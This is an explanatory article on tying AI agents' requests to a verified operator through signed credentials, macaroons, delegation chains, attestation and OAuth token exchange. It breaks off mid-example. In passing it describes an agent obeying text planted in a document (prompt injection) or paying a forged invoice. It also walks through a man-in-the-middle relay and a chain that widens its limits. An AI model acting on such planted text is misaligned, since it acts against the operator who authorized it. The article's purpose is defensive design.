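# Binding AI agent actions to a verified operator with chained credentials and attestation

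## What a service needs to know about an agent's request

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act on other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and pay bills, and much of this work requires the agent to send requests to systems that others own. The service is the system that receives such a request and decides whether to honour it. Technical standards call it the "relying party". The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Binding an agent's actions to a verified operator means giving the service evidence, which it can check for itself, that a particular request can be traced to a particular operator.

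That evidence takes the form of credentials, which are signed statements about a key or a party. Designers can chain credentials, so that a service should accept one only if another that it names or contains is also valid. A chain can also include attestation, which is signed evidence about the hardware and software that hold a key or run a program. Most of the cryptography is decades old, but its use for AI agents is recent, and much of the work still consists of proposals and drafts.

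### One payment, from login to API

Alice is a clerk at a freight company. One afternoon she authorizes an agent to pay one supplier's invoices, up to 500 euros, until 17:00. The agent delegates one payment of 120 euros to a sub-agent, whose authority expires at 15:30. The supplier takes payments through an API (an interface for requests from other programs) and charges them to the freight company's account. In this example, the freight company is the operator, Alice is the human who approves, and the supplier's API is the service.

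The 120-euro request comes about as follows:

1. Alice logs in to her company's systems. The login server checks who she is and opens a session, a record that this browser belongs to Alice for the next few hours. The browser keeps a secret string and sends it along with every click, so that she does not have to log in each time.
2. Alice tells the agent what to do and confirms the limits. If she signs them, the result is a mandate: a statement signed by a human approver that limits what an agent may do, where and until when.
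3. An authorization server, the system that checks a party's credentials and issues access tokens for services, gives the agent a token for the supplier's API.
4. The runtime passes Alice's instruction and the invoices to the model. "Runtime" means the software and machine that run the agent, pass text to the model and carry out its tool calls.
5. The model puts out a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a function and its inputs. In this case the call hands the 120-euro payment to the sub-agent, together with a narrower credential.
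6. The sub-agent's model puts out a tool call of its own, and its runtime sends the payment request to the supplier.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway for checking such calls and identifies the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". The runtime opens the connection and handles the key, so the model needs neither. The exchange between runtime and model can also take many rounds. A flow diagram in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), shows the agent fetching tools and data for the model several times. Alice may have left her desk long before the request goes out. The supplier sees only the last step, so any information about the earlier ones must arrive with the request or through a channel the supplier already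 trusts.

### Keys, signatures and tokens

A key pair consists of two values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. If someone changes an amount in the signed message from 120 euros to 1,200, the check fails. With a sound signature scheme, nobody can practically derive the private key from the public key.

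A valid signature shows which key signed a request, but not who owns the key. To identify the owner, the service can check a certificate, which is an issuer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The service must already know the issuer's public key and trust the issuer to have checked the name.

Tokens are usually more specific and expire sooner. An access token for the supplier's API might contain the issuer's name, the service it is meant for, the operation it allows and an expiry time, all signed by the authorization server. OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for issuing such tokens, and OpenID Connect adds a token with information about the user's login.

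Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. If the sub-agent's runtime writes its token to a log file, an intruder who reads the log can use the token until 15:30. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, lists configuration files, markdown files and logs as places where people often leave such secrets in plaintext.

The usual remedy is proof of possession, in which the sender uses a fresh signature to show that it controls the private key tied to a credential. The token contains the sub-agent's public key or a hash of it. With each request, the sub-agent signs new data, such as the API's address, the time and a random number, and the supplier checks the signature against the key in the token. An intruder who has copied only the token cannot produce this signature. The same NIST post recommends one such method, an OAuth extension called DPoP,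 as a defence against many kinds of token theft.

The private key is now the weak spot, because an intruder can copy it too if it is stored in an ordinary file. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) regard the common practice of periodically replacing software keys as a way to compensate for the risk of copying. They propose keeping the key inside hardware that signs with it but never releases it. A signature from such a key still shows only that the hardware used the key, not what made it do so.

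### Five parties behind one request

Alice's invoice payment involves five parties, although people tend to say that "the agent" paid. Each party can confirm something different.

| Party | In the example | What this party can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The freight company | That the agent is its own, and what it may spend |
| Approving human | Alice | That she set the limit and the deadline |
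| Model developer | The firm that trained the model | Which model produced the text, if the firm also runs the model |
| Runtime host | A cloud provider | Which machine and software were running |
| Service | The supplier | What request arrived, and when |

One party can hold several of these roles. A sole trader who runs a downloaded model on her own laptop is the operator, the approving human and the host, while the model's developer knows nothing about the payment. When different parties hold the roles, one party's signature cannot replace another's. The cloud provider may truthfully confirm that a machine loaded the right software without knowing whether the freight company owes anyone 120 euros.

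The gateway in *aiAuthZ* separates the roles of user, runtime and administrator. Each user has their own key. The runtime authenticates with a separate token that never represents a user. The administrator issues tokens, sets the policy and exports the audit records.

An agent's description of itself is much weaker evidence. Google's A2A protocol lets agents of different organisations find and contact each other using "Agent Cards", files that list an agent's name, address, skills and authentication requirements. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the relevant technologies, objects that operators write these cards themselves. No third party attests to where the model came from or how it behaves, and a malicious operator can publish any card it chooses. The supplier should therefore give no weight to the freight company's name on a card.

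### Authentication, authorization and attribution

Authentication establishes which party is making a request, or at least which key it is using. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. Attribution links an action, usually after the fact, to the person or organisation responsible for it.

Authentication, authorization and attribution are separate, and a request can have one without the others. If the sub-agent proves possession of its key but asks to pay 600 euros without authorization to spend that much, the supplier has authenticated it and should still refuse. A request made with a stolen bearer token for 120 euros may pass the authorization check although the supplier has no idea who sent it. If the freight company gives ten agents the same key, the supplier can trace a payment to the company, but the company cannot tell from the signature which agent made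 it.

For payments, the parties often want non-repudiation, which means attribution strong enough that the operator cannot plausibly deny the action later. The user keys in *aiAuthZ* are HMAC keys, which are secrets for computing a check code. The verifier needs the same secret as the sender, so an outsider who later examines the code cannot tell which of the two made it. A signature from a private key that only one party holds avoids this problem.

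Agents are also harder to authenticate than people. When Alice logs in, the server checks that she is the same person who enrolled with the company years ago. An agent may exist for a single task, and its operator can replace it at any time. *AI Identity* concludes that authentication has to shift towards attesting short-lived, replaceable programs and binding them cryptographically to the people or organisations they act for.

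### The four questions

Nguyen-Huu and his co-authors, who work at the security company WinMagic, start from a complaint about existing credentials: many of them prove that an issuer authorised somebody and leave everything else implicit. Their text is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many Internet standards. The version of July 2026 has no formal standing there, expires in January 2027 and has no section on implementations or measurements. Its value here lies in its division of what a service may need to know into three questions, which for the 120-euro payment come out as follows:

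1. Authority: who granted the power to act? The supplier needs a path from the freight company, which it knows as a customer, to a sub-agent that may pay 120 euros until 15:30.
2. Instance: is the live endpoint taking part the one that holds the registered key? The sub-agent answers this by signing with that key during the current exchange, for example while it sets up the encrypted connection.
3. Conditions: do the required circumstances hold at this moment? The freight company might require that the runtime still has the software it approved, and that Alice's login session is still open.

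Valid authority, the right instance and current conditions are separate requirements, and a request can satisfy one without satisfying the others. An intruder who has copied the runtime and an unprotected key has a token with valid authority, but the intruder's requests come from the wrong instance. If Alice reports her laptop stolen at 14:00 and the company ends her session, the authority and the instance may be unchanged, but a condition has failed.

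Nguyen-Huu and colleagues want the instance check to do part of the condition check. In their design the hardware lets the key work only while the conditions hold, so a successful signature is evidence that they do. The supplier also needs some evidence of the rule that governs the key. Without it, they concede, the claim about conditions "is only an assertion". A signature made when a connection opens at 14:00 shows nothing about conditions at 14:40, because an open connection does not use the key again. The draft therefore forbids implementers to present the signature as continuing evidence.

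This list leaves out a fourth question, which is whether the operator wanted this particular action. Suppose the agent reads a forged invoice for 120 euros, with the right supplier's name and a plausible reference, and passes it on for payment. The freight company did grant the authority, the registered sub-agent is making the request, and every condition holds, but Alice would have refused if she had looked. The same problem arises when an agent pays a genuine invoice twice, or obeys text planted in a document as though Alice had written it (prompt injection). The draft does not claim to cover this. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues write that their proof does not establish human authorization, the scope of the operation or "the sufficiency of an action", and leave these to other mechanisms.

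A technical solution may close part of the gap between a general permission and a single request. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) observes that existing mechanisms establish identity and delegate authority but give no cryptographic evidence that a specific request satisfies the policy in force. It includes a proof of concept for parts of its model, based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It treats binding the identity, the request and the running program as separate problems, and calls the separation between them a central open problem. Even with a flawless proof of this kind, the forged invoice could still be paid, because the proof would show only that the payment fits Alice's rule, which allows any invoice from the supplier up to 500 euros.

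Asking Alice about every payment would come closer to what she wants, as long as she reads the requests. But NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many prompts from an agent learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving.

### What a password or a copied API key would tell the supplier

Alice could instead give the agent her password for the supplier's customer portal. The supplier's log would then show that Alice signed in and paid 120 euros, with no sign that an agent or sub-agent had acted for her. The supplier couldn't enforce the 500-euro limit or the 17:00 deadline, because they would exist only in Alice's instructions, and the agent could do anything her account allows. To revoke the agent's access, she would have to change her password.

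The supplier therefore concludes that the request was made on Alice's authority. This is roughly right, but only by accident, and the supplier has learned nothing about the instance or the conditions. NIST considers the resulting gap in accountability particularly serious for financial transactions and the sharing of health information. It says much the same happens when an agent runs on a person's own computer under their local account. The agent can then impersonate the user with all of the user's access, without anyone giving it a password.

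An API key is a long secret string that the supplier issues to the freight company for use by its programs. If the agent sends the key, the supplier learns only that the sender has it. The sender could be the agent, the sub-agent, a colleague's spreadsheet macro or a thief. NIST states that static API keys and bearer tokens "do not prove identity". It adds that API keys give broad access with no finer limits, whereas a long-lived bearer token can contain some information about its scope.

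The post's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, and to bind these to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The log could then distinguish "Alice paid" from "an agent paid on Alice's authority". NIST considers OAuth and SPIFFE (a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs) an adequate starting point for companies. It considers consumers' agents a harder problem, because the business receiving the request has little or no control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell the agent from its user.

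### What NIST regards as unsettled

The NIST concept paper, a February 2026 draft, proposed a project on agent identity. It came from the institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example solutions with commercial products. The draft included questions for the public to answer by 2 April, which touch on all four matters a supplier has to settle.

Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to limit an agent's access to what it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also ask whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context does, for instance when it gains access to new tools. Their questions about the live instance cover what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether its identity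 should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. On what the operator wanted, they ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorization so that nobody can repudiate them.

Although the NIST paper is a call for comments, it already lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and other existing standards as candidates for the project, so its open questions are mainly about how to adapt and combine them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose community group on AI and identity commented on a related NIST request for information in March, also saw a gap in deployment, because agent systems expect fine-grained results from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

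NIST received more than 600 responses to the concept paper, and on 27 October it published ten design tenets for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets give every agent its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI), still has the status "Soliciting Comments" and refers to a draft project description as forthcoming.

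The project's first phase also covers only part of the supplier's problem. Booth and colleagues limit it to uses within enterprises, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach, and they exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The freight company can expect guidance on managing Alice's agent. But that agent is external to the supplier, and if a request comes from an operator the supplier has never dealt with, it falls into the category that NIST has postponed.

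## How one signed credential is made to depend on another

The supplier recorded the freight company's public key when the company became a customer. It has no record of the sub-agent, whose key was created minutes ago. A chain of credentials must lead from the company's key to the sub-agent's, and each credential must be valid only if the one before it is. There are several ways to create that dependence.

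### Keys, hashes and countersignatures

The most common method is for the parent credential to name the child's public key. In the example, the company certifies Alice's key, Alice signs a credential for the agent's key, and the agent signs one for the sub-agent's key (PK stands for a public key and SK for the matching private key):

```
C0 = { key: PK_alice, name: "Alice" }               signed with SK_company
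L0 = { key: PK_agent, max: 500, until: 17:00 }      signed with SK_alice
L1 = { key: PK_sub,   max: 120, until: 15:30 }      signed with SK_agent
```

The supplier already knows the company's key and uses it to verify C0, which contains Alice's key. Alice's key verifies L0, which contains the agent's key. The agent's key verifies L1, and so on down to the sub-agent, which signs the payment request. Without L0, the supplier cannot connect the key that signed L1 to Alice or the company.

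X.509, the certificate format that websites use, originally let only certificate authorities sign other certificates, so ordinary users could not. The IETF made an exception in 2004 with the proxy certificates of RFC 3820. Proxy certificates came from grid computing, where a scientist's job might run for hours on other institutions' machines after she had gone home. The user's own key signs a short-lived certificate for a new key pair. The new certificate's name is the user's name with one component added, and an extension specifies how much of her authority is passed on and, optionally, how many further proxies may follow. Software that does not recognise the extension must reject the certificate, which prevents older software from treating a limited proxy as the user.

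Naming a key leaves one gap. L1 depends on the agent's key, but not on L0 in particular. If Bob, another clerk, has given the same agent key a limit of 5,000 euros, L1 fits under Bob's credential as well as under Alice's, and someone could present the 120-euro payment as Bob's. A hash of the parent inside the child rules out this kind of substitution (a form of chain splicing):

```
L1 = { parent: SHA-256(L0), key: PK_sub, max: 120, until: 15:30 }

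signed with SK_agent
```

The hash gives no authority by itself, since anyone who has a copy of L0 can compute it. The supplier still has to check that the key named in L0 signed L1. If Alice renews L0 with a later deadline, its hash changes and the agent must reissue L1, whereas a child that depends only on the key would not need to be reissued. The link also breaks if a program reads L0 and writes it out again with different spacing, because the hash depends on the exact bytes. Signatures break in the same way, so Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, requires verifiers to check each signature over the exact bytes they received.

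A third method is a countersignature, which is a signature over another signature. If the company's finance department has to approve Alice's mandate, the result could look like this:

```
S1 = Sign(SK_alice,   L0)
S2 = Sign(SK_finance, L0 + S1)
```

S2 covers S1, so it shows that finance signed after Alice, and nobody can move S2 to a copy that somebody else signed. However, S1 does not depend on S2 unless the supplier has a rule that Alice's signature counts only together with finance's. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) puts such a rule into the certificate itself. An authority that is normally offline issues a long-lived certificate, which takes effect only with a short-lived confirmation from an online server.

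### Macaroons

Macaroons produce a similar dependence with keyed hashes and no public-key signatures. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them as a more restrictive replacement for cookies and other bearer tokens. The keyed hashes are HMACs, check codes that only someone with the secret key can compute, and nobody can work back from a code to its key. In a macaroon, each code serves as the key for the next:

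```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, c1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, c2)
...
sn = HMAC(s(n-1), cn)
```

*K* is a root key that only the supplier knows, and *id* is a public identifier that lets the supplier find *K*. The values *c1* to *cn* are caveats, conditions that a request must meet. The macaroon contains *id*, the caveats and the last code, *sn*, but none of the earlier codes.

Suppose the supplier issues a macaroon with code *s0* to the freight company. Alice's software adds the caveat "amount ≤ 500, time < 17:00" and gives the agent *s1*. The agent adds "amount ≤ 120, time < 15:30" and gives the sub-agent *s2*, all without contacting the supplier. When the payment request arrives, the supplier recomputes the codes from *K*, compares the last one with the code it received, and checks every caveat against the request. The sub-agent could use *s2* to add another caveat, but it would need *s1* to remove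 the agent's caveat, and it cannot recover *s1*. Adding "amount ≤ 900" would not raise the limit, because the supplier would still enforce the earlier limit of 500.

A caveat can also demand a second macaroon from another party. If the company wants the credential to work only while Alice's session is open, it can add this after the first caveat:

```
r   = a fresh random key
cId = Enc(K_login, r + "Alice's session is open")
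vId = Enc(s1, r)
s2  = HMAC(s1, vId + cId)
```

The holder takes *cId* to the company's login server, which decrypts it, looks up Alice's session and returns a "discharge" macaroon. The discharge starts from HMAC(*r*, *cId*) and can have its own caveats, such as a two-minute expiry. The supplier recomputes *s1*, uses it to decrypt *vId* and obtain *r*, and can then verify the discharge. The supplier and the login server need no relationship with each other. This is the most useful part of the design for this topic, because a spending credential can't be used without fresh evidence of a login.

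Macaroons also required little computation. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. Their public-key variant needs a new key pair at every link. Modern elliptic-curve keys take far less time to generate, so the gap has narrowed. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) provides formal support for the construction's security. According to Birgisson and colleagues, López-Alt's proofs also showed that the encryption of caveat identifiers must detect tampering.

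However, only the supplier, which holds *K*, can verify a macaroon, so macaroons offer no more non-repudiation than other HMACs. The caveats also don't record who added them, so the supplier sees two limits but cannot tell from the codes that an agent set one of them. A basic macaroon is a bearer token, although a caveat can require a fresh signature from a named public key. In slides on using macaroons as OAuth tokens, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them.

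### The logic of "speaks for"

A supplier that holds several signed statements needs rules for what follows from them. Lampson and colleagues, who worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, wrote such rules as a small logic. Its subjects are principals, which can be people, machines, programs or keys, and it has five basic expressions:

- *A* says *s*: principal *A* makes statement *s*. If *A* is a key, this means a valid signature on *s*.
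- *A* ∧ *B* says *s*: both make the statement.
- *A*|*B* says *s*: *A* quotes *B*, that is, *A* says that *B* says *s*. *A* may be mistaken or lying.
- *A* ⇒ *B*: *A* speaks for *B*. When *A* says something, the verifier may proceed as if *B* had said it.
- *B* for *A*: *B* acting on *A*'s behalf.

The logic relies mainly on two rules. Under the handoff rule, if *A′* ⇒ *A* and *A′* says (*B* ⇒ *A*), then *B* ⇒ *A*, so anyone who can speak for Alice can let someone else speak for her. The delegation axiom is (*A* ∧ *B*|*A*) ⇒ (*B* for *A*), which means that Alice and an agent quoting her can together speak for "the agent on behalf of Alice".

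The sub-agent's authority follows in seven steps. Let *A* be Alice, *G* the agent's key and *S* the sub-agent's key.

1. The supplier accepts that the company's key speaks for the company's clerks. That key says that Alice's key speaks for *A*, so by the handoff rule it does.
2. Alice's key signs the statement *G*|*A* ⇒ (*G* for *A*).
3. The agent accepts the delegation by signing the same statement, quoting Alice.
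4. *A* and *G*|*A* have now both made the statement, and by the delegation axiom they jointly speak for *G* for *A*. The handoff rule gives *G*|*A* ⇒ (*G* for *A*).
5. Write *B* for the compound principal "*G* for *A*". The agent, quoting Alice, signs *S*|*B* ⇒ (*S* for *B*). By step 4, this counts as a statement by *B*.
6. The sub-agent accepts by signing the same statement, quoting *B*. The reasoning of step 4 gives *S*|*B* ⇒ (*S* for *B*).
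7. The sub-agent signs "*B* says: pay 120 euros". The supplier may conclude that *S* for (*G* for *A*) says "pay 120 euros".

The supplier then checks whether an agent acting for an agent acting for Alice may charge the freight company's account. The compound name identifies all three parties, whereas a shared password would identify only Alice. Steps 3 and 6 include acceptances because *B* for *A* combines the authority of both parties, and a program should not lend its own authority by accident.

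The conclusion, "*A* says *s*", only permits the supplier to proceed as though Alice had uttered *s*. She "may not be present and may never have seen *s*", as Lampson and colleagues put it. A forged invoice for 120 euros produces the same seven steps.

The derivation also omits the 500-euro limit, because the basic form of "speaks for" covers every statement. Lampson and colleagues mention a qualified version that applies only to certain statements, such as requests to read one file, but they do not develop it. Alice's case needs that version. Her delegation would cover the set *T₀* of payments to this supplier of up to 500 euros, and the agent's delegation would cover the set *T₁* of payments of up to 120 euros. The conclusion then holds only for payments in both sets. It also holds only until the first of its premises expires, which here is at 15:30.

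### Login sessions and loaded programs

The same logic can describe Alice's session. Lampson and colleagues assume that a user's private key is available only while she logs in, for example because it sits on a smart card. Her key therefore signs one long-lived delegation at login. It goes jointly to the workstation's key *Kw* and to a session key *Kl* that the workstation has just created:

```
K_alice says (Kw ∧ Kl)|K_alice ⇒ Kw for K_alice
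Kl      says Kw ⇒ Kl                             (short-lived)
```

The second certificate lets the workstation act alone until it expires, and the workstation must use *Kl* to renew it. At logout the workstation deletes the private half of *Kl*. The long-lived delegation still exists, but nobody can renew the second certificate, so the workstation loses Alice's authority within about 30 minutes. Any agent delegation that depends on the workstation's authority lapses too.

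That is awkward if Alice wants the agent to keep working after she goes home. Lampson and colleagues saw the same difficulty with batch jobs and suggested a highly available server to keep renewing the credentials the user had chosen. They had not worked out the details, and called it "a tricky exercise" in balancing convenience, availability and security.

The logic represents programs as roles. A machine *M* running program *P* makes statements as the principal "*M* as *P*", which has less authority than *M* itself. The machine identifies the program by hashing its code, and a trusted party signs certificates stating which hashes belong to approved software. At boot, the machine uses a protected key to certify a new key for the operating system it has loaded, then hides the protected key until the next reset so that one operating system cannot impersonate another on the same machine.

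In one of their worked examples, an accounting program sends a request as "WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl", which names the workstation, its operating system, the program and the user. A service can trust that combination and refuse the same user with a different program. The chain still depends on the machine at its start, because the service has to trust the machine's report of which program is running. Wobber, Abadi and colleagues (1994) described an implementation of the design in *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* and judged it efficient enough for "a substantial user community".

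### Checking that no link widens

The supplier enforces every caveat in a macaroon, so a later holder cannot widen the permissions it grants. With a chain of signed certificates, an agent can sign a credential for 5,000 euros even if its own limit is lower, so the supplier has to compare each certificate with its parent to detect this.

Hassan's September 2026 draft defines the comparison for agents that work across several organisations. It is an individual Internet-Draft, and it expires in March 2027. Its author has written an open-source proof of concept that covers part of it, which has had no external review and which no organisation has adopted. The draft has three rules for every link after the first:

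1. Scope: the child's set of capabilities must be a subset of the parent's.
2. Conditions: every condition on the parent must also appear on the child and be at least as strict.
3. Expiry: the child must not expire later than the parent.

Capabilities are plain strings, which the verifier compares byte for byte. If Alice grants "pay-up-to-500" and the agent passes on "pay-up-to-120", the verifier rejects the chain, although 120 is less than 500. Amounts have to go into the conditions, where the draft allows ordered comparisons such as "the child's maximum must not exceed the parent's". Its initial list of eight conditions includes account tenure and a cap on the number of write operations, but not an amount of money. A verifier must reject any condition it doesn't recognise, so someone would have to register a payment ceiling before Alice could use one.

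With such a ceiling added, and with the draft's ten steps condensed, the algorithm looks like this:

```
verify(request, chain L0 ... Ln, now):
  reject if the chain is longer than the configured maximum
  reject if the sender's signature on request and chain fails
  reject if any link's own signature fails
  reject if L0 fails under an issuer key configured in advance
  for i = 1 to n:
    reject if scope(Li) is not a subset of scope(Li-1)
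    for each condition on Li-1:
      reject if Li omits it or loosens it
    reject if expiry(Li) is later than expiry(Li-1)
  reject if any attestation lacks the nonce for this exchange
  reject if any link has expired at time now
  reject if the operation exceeds its class or the write budget
  apply the service's own policy
```

The nonce is a random value that the supplier issues for one exchange. Every rejection must look the same to the sender, because a sender who knew which check failed could use that information to search for a chain that passes.

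Two chains arrive at 15:10. "Writes" is the maximum number of operations that change something, and no payment has yet used any of them.

| Chain | Link | Scope | Ceiling | Writes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | L0: Alice to agent | invoice:pay | 500 | 3 | 17:00 |
| First | L1: agent to sub-agent | invoice:pay | 120 | 1 | 15:30 |
| Second | L0: Alice to agent | invoice:pay | 500 | 3 | 17:00 |
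| Second | L1: agent to sub-agent | invoice:pay | 900 | 3 | 16:30 |
| Second | L2: sub-agent to another | invoice:pay | 120 | 1 | 15:30 |

Assume that all signatures and nonces are valid. In the first chain, the scopes are equal, 120 is below 500, 1 is below 3, and 15:30 comes before 17:00. Neither link has expired. The payment uses one write. If Alice had left out the write budget, the default of zero would have blocked the payment. The supplier's own policy then compares the requested amount with the 120-euro ceiling, because the draft does not check the arguments of individual calls.

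The verifier must reject the whole second chain because the step from L0 to L1 raises the ceiling from 500 to 900. The last link grants no more than the first chain's last link did, and the step from L1 to L2 is correct, so a verifier that checked only the last link or the last pair would accept the chain. Hassan includes a test case like this for that reason, along with one in which a child omits a condition, which has the same effect as loosening it. He derived these test cases by hand, and nobody has yet run them against an implementation.

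A verifier could instead apply the lowest ceiling in the second chain, as it would with a macaroon, and allow 120 euros. This would be safe for amounts and deadlines as long as the verifier read every link. Rejecting the chain is stricter and blocks a request that Alice's limit would have covered, but it keeps the supplier from acting on a chain in which one participant has claimed more than it received.

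### The parent that remains valid

After issuing the 120-euro credential, the agent still holds the 500-euro one. An intruder who steals the agent's key at 15:00 can spend up to 500 euros until 17:00. Attenuation protects Alice from the sub-agent but not from the agent. The agent could delete its broader credential after delegating, but the supplier can't confirm that it did. Hassan acknowledges the problem but offers no fix of his own, and refers to another draft that lists short lifetimes, binding tokens to their holder and published status lists as mitigations.

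Delegation can even raise the total spent. If the sub-agent pays 120 euros and the agent then pays 500, the supplier has charged 620 euros, although each credential has stayed within its limit. If Alice meant 500 euros in all, somebody has to keep a running total outside the credential. Otherwise, a sender could present an older copy with more money left on it.

Hassan's write budget raises the same problem, except that it limits the number of operations. The verifier stores the count under a hash of the root credential's signature. All descendants of Alice's credential therefore share one count, and a new sub-agent doesn't get a new allowance. The verifier must prevent two simultaneous requests from both using the last unit. But separate verifiers don't share their counts, so a chain that works at four services can use its full budget at each one. The supplier could keep a total in euros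 in the same way, since only its own API takes these payments.

A chain of credentials expires at the earliest deadline in it. Macaroons follow the same rule when they serve as OAuth tokens, according to Madden. Revoking a credential, which means cancelling it before its deadline, is harder than letting it expire because the supplier has to learn about the cancellation. If Alice reports her laptop stolen at 14:00, L0 stays valid until 17:00 and L1 until 15:30 under Hassan's draft, which has no revocation mechanism.

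In Lampson and colleagues' design, a delegation lasts about 30 minutes, and its holder must then ask for a new one. If the holder's own authority came from someone else, the request travels up the chain and back down. Alice can cancel everything below her by not renewing. The supplier checks every certificate in the chain, so a longer chain takes no longer to expire. Checking a certificate took 15 milliseconds on 1992 hardware, less than 0.001% of half an hour.

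Renewal requires the source to be reachable, and it is hard to keep a server both highly available and highly secure. Lampson and colleagues therefore pair an offline authority with an online server. The online server can cancel a certificate quickly by withholding its confirmation, but it cannot grant access on its own. An attacker who takes it over can, at worst, delay revocation.

With macaroons, the supplier can delete the root key, which immediately cancels every credential derived from it, including those of other agents the company may have authorized from the same macaroon. To cancel only one branch, the supplier can keep a list of invalid macaroons, or whoever creates the branch can add a caveat that requires a fresh discharge from a revocation service. Once the service stops issuing discharges for the branch, it stops working when its last discharge expires.

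### Two valid authentications that do not belong together

A service may authenticate an encrypted connection in one step and a user in another. Even if both checks succeed, the user may not be at the other end of the connection. Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2003) showed why in *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols*, where they examined wireless network login methods that ran an older protocol inside an encrypted tunnel.

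Suppose the supplier's portal works this way. The tunnel proves the supplier's identity to the client, and the client then proves that it is Alice by signing a random challenge inside the tunnel. An intruder can proceed as follows:

1. The intruder opens a tunnel to the supplier and claims to be Alice.
2. The supplier sends a challenge through the tunnel.
3. The intruder poses as a Wi-Fi access point that Alice's laptop is trying to join, and passes the challenge to the laptop as its own.
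4. The laptop signs the challenge, because it uses the same login method outside tunnels too.
5. The intruder sends the signature through the tunnel, and the supplier accepts it.

The tunnel did end at the supplier, and Alice's key did sign the challenge, but the intruder holds the tunnel's encryption keys and can send payment requests that the supplier will treat as Alice's. In the terms of the logic, the supplier needs the statement "this channel speaks for Alice", which nobody has made. Lampson and colleagues warned in 1992 that such a statement must name the channel. Referring only to "the channel that carries this message" is not enough, because an attacker can copy the message to another channel.

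The repair is to connect the two authentications cryptographically. Alice's laptop can sign the challenge together with a value that identifies its own connection, a technique known as channel binding. In the attack, the laptop's connection leads to the intruder and has a different identifier from the tunnel to the supplier, so the supplier's check fails. Alternatively, both ends can derive the session key from the tunnel's secret and a secret from Alice's login:

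```
session key = KDF(tunnel secret, login secret)
```

A key derivation function (KDF) mixes its inputs into a new key. The intruder knows the tunnel secret but not the login secret, so it cannot use the session after relaying the login. This version works only if the login method produces a secret.

Channel binding depends on an identifier that is unique to one connection. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and Pironti (2015), in *Verified Contributive Channel Bindings for Compound Authentication*, found that the identifiers in widely used protocols were not always unique. An intruder with one connection to each side could sometimes manipulate the key exchanges so that both connections had the same identifier, and the relay then worked again. They called for "contributive" bindings, which depend on input from both endpoints so that neither can force the result.

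Macaroons need a similar precaution. Suppose a phishing site poses as the supplier, and the sub-agent sends it a payment request and the discharge that confirms Alice's open session. The site could then use that discharge to satisfy the same caveat in a macaroon of its own. Birgisson and colleagues therefore require the client to bind each discharge to the main macaroon before sending it, so that the discharge won't work with any other macaroon. The client can do this by replacing the discharge's code *d* with a hash of *d* and the main macaroon's code *s*.

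Putting the same key in two signed credentials ties them together. If the login server signs only "Alice's session is open until 15:45", anyone with a copy can attach it to a different request. An attacker can relay attestation evidence in much the same way. If the server instead signs "Alice's session is open until 15:45, for use with PK_sub", the supplier can require that PK_sub also appear in the delegation chain, and can require a fresh signature from that key over the current connection.

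## Delegation chains in the tokens that agents use

In the signed chains of the previous section, Alice signs a credential for the agent, and the agent signs one for the sub-agent. In OAuth, by contrast, an authorization server issues every token, and an agent that wants to pass on authority asks the server for a new one. The server's signature covers the whole token, including the list of parties that have handled Alice's authority. The supplier can verify that signature but must trust that the server compiled the list correctly.

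### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), published as the IETF standard RFC 8693, defines how to request such a token. One of its main uses is to let a server call another server on a user's behalf, and agents can follow the same steps.

Each request contains a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf somebody wants to act. It can also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting. Suppose the freight company runs the authorization server and the supplier accepts its tokens. Alice's chain then takes two exchanges:

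1. The agent sends the server Alice's token as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. It adds the address of the supplier's API and the scope it wants, "invoice:pay".
2. The server checks that both tokens are valid. It can also authenticate the agent, check whether Alice's token allows this agent to act for her, and apply the company's own policy.
3. The server issues token A. Its subject is Alice and its actor is the agent.
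4. To hand over the 120-euro payment, the agent makes a second request, with token A as the subject token and the sub-agent's token as the actor token.
5. The server repeats its checks and issues token B. The subject is still Alice, the sub-agent is now the actor, and the agent moves down one level.
6. The sub-agent sends token B to the supplier with the payment request.

Token B looks like this, except that a real token gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970:

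```
{
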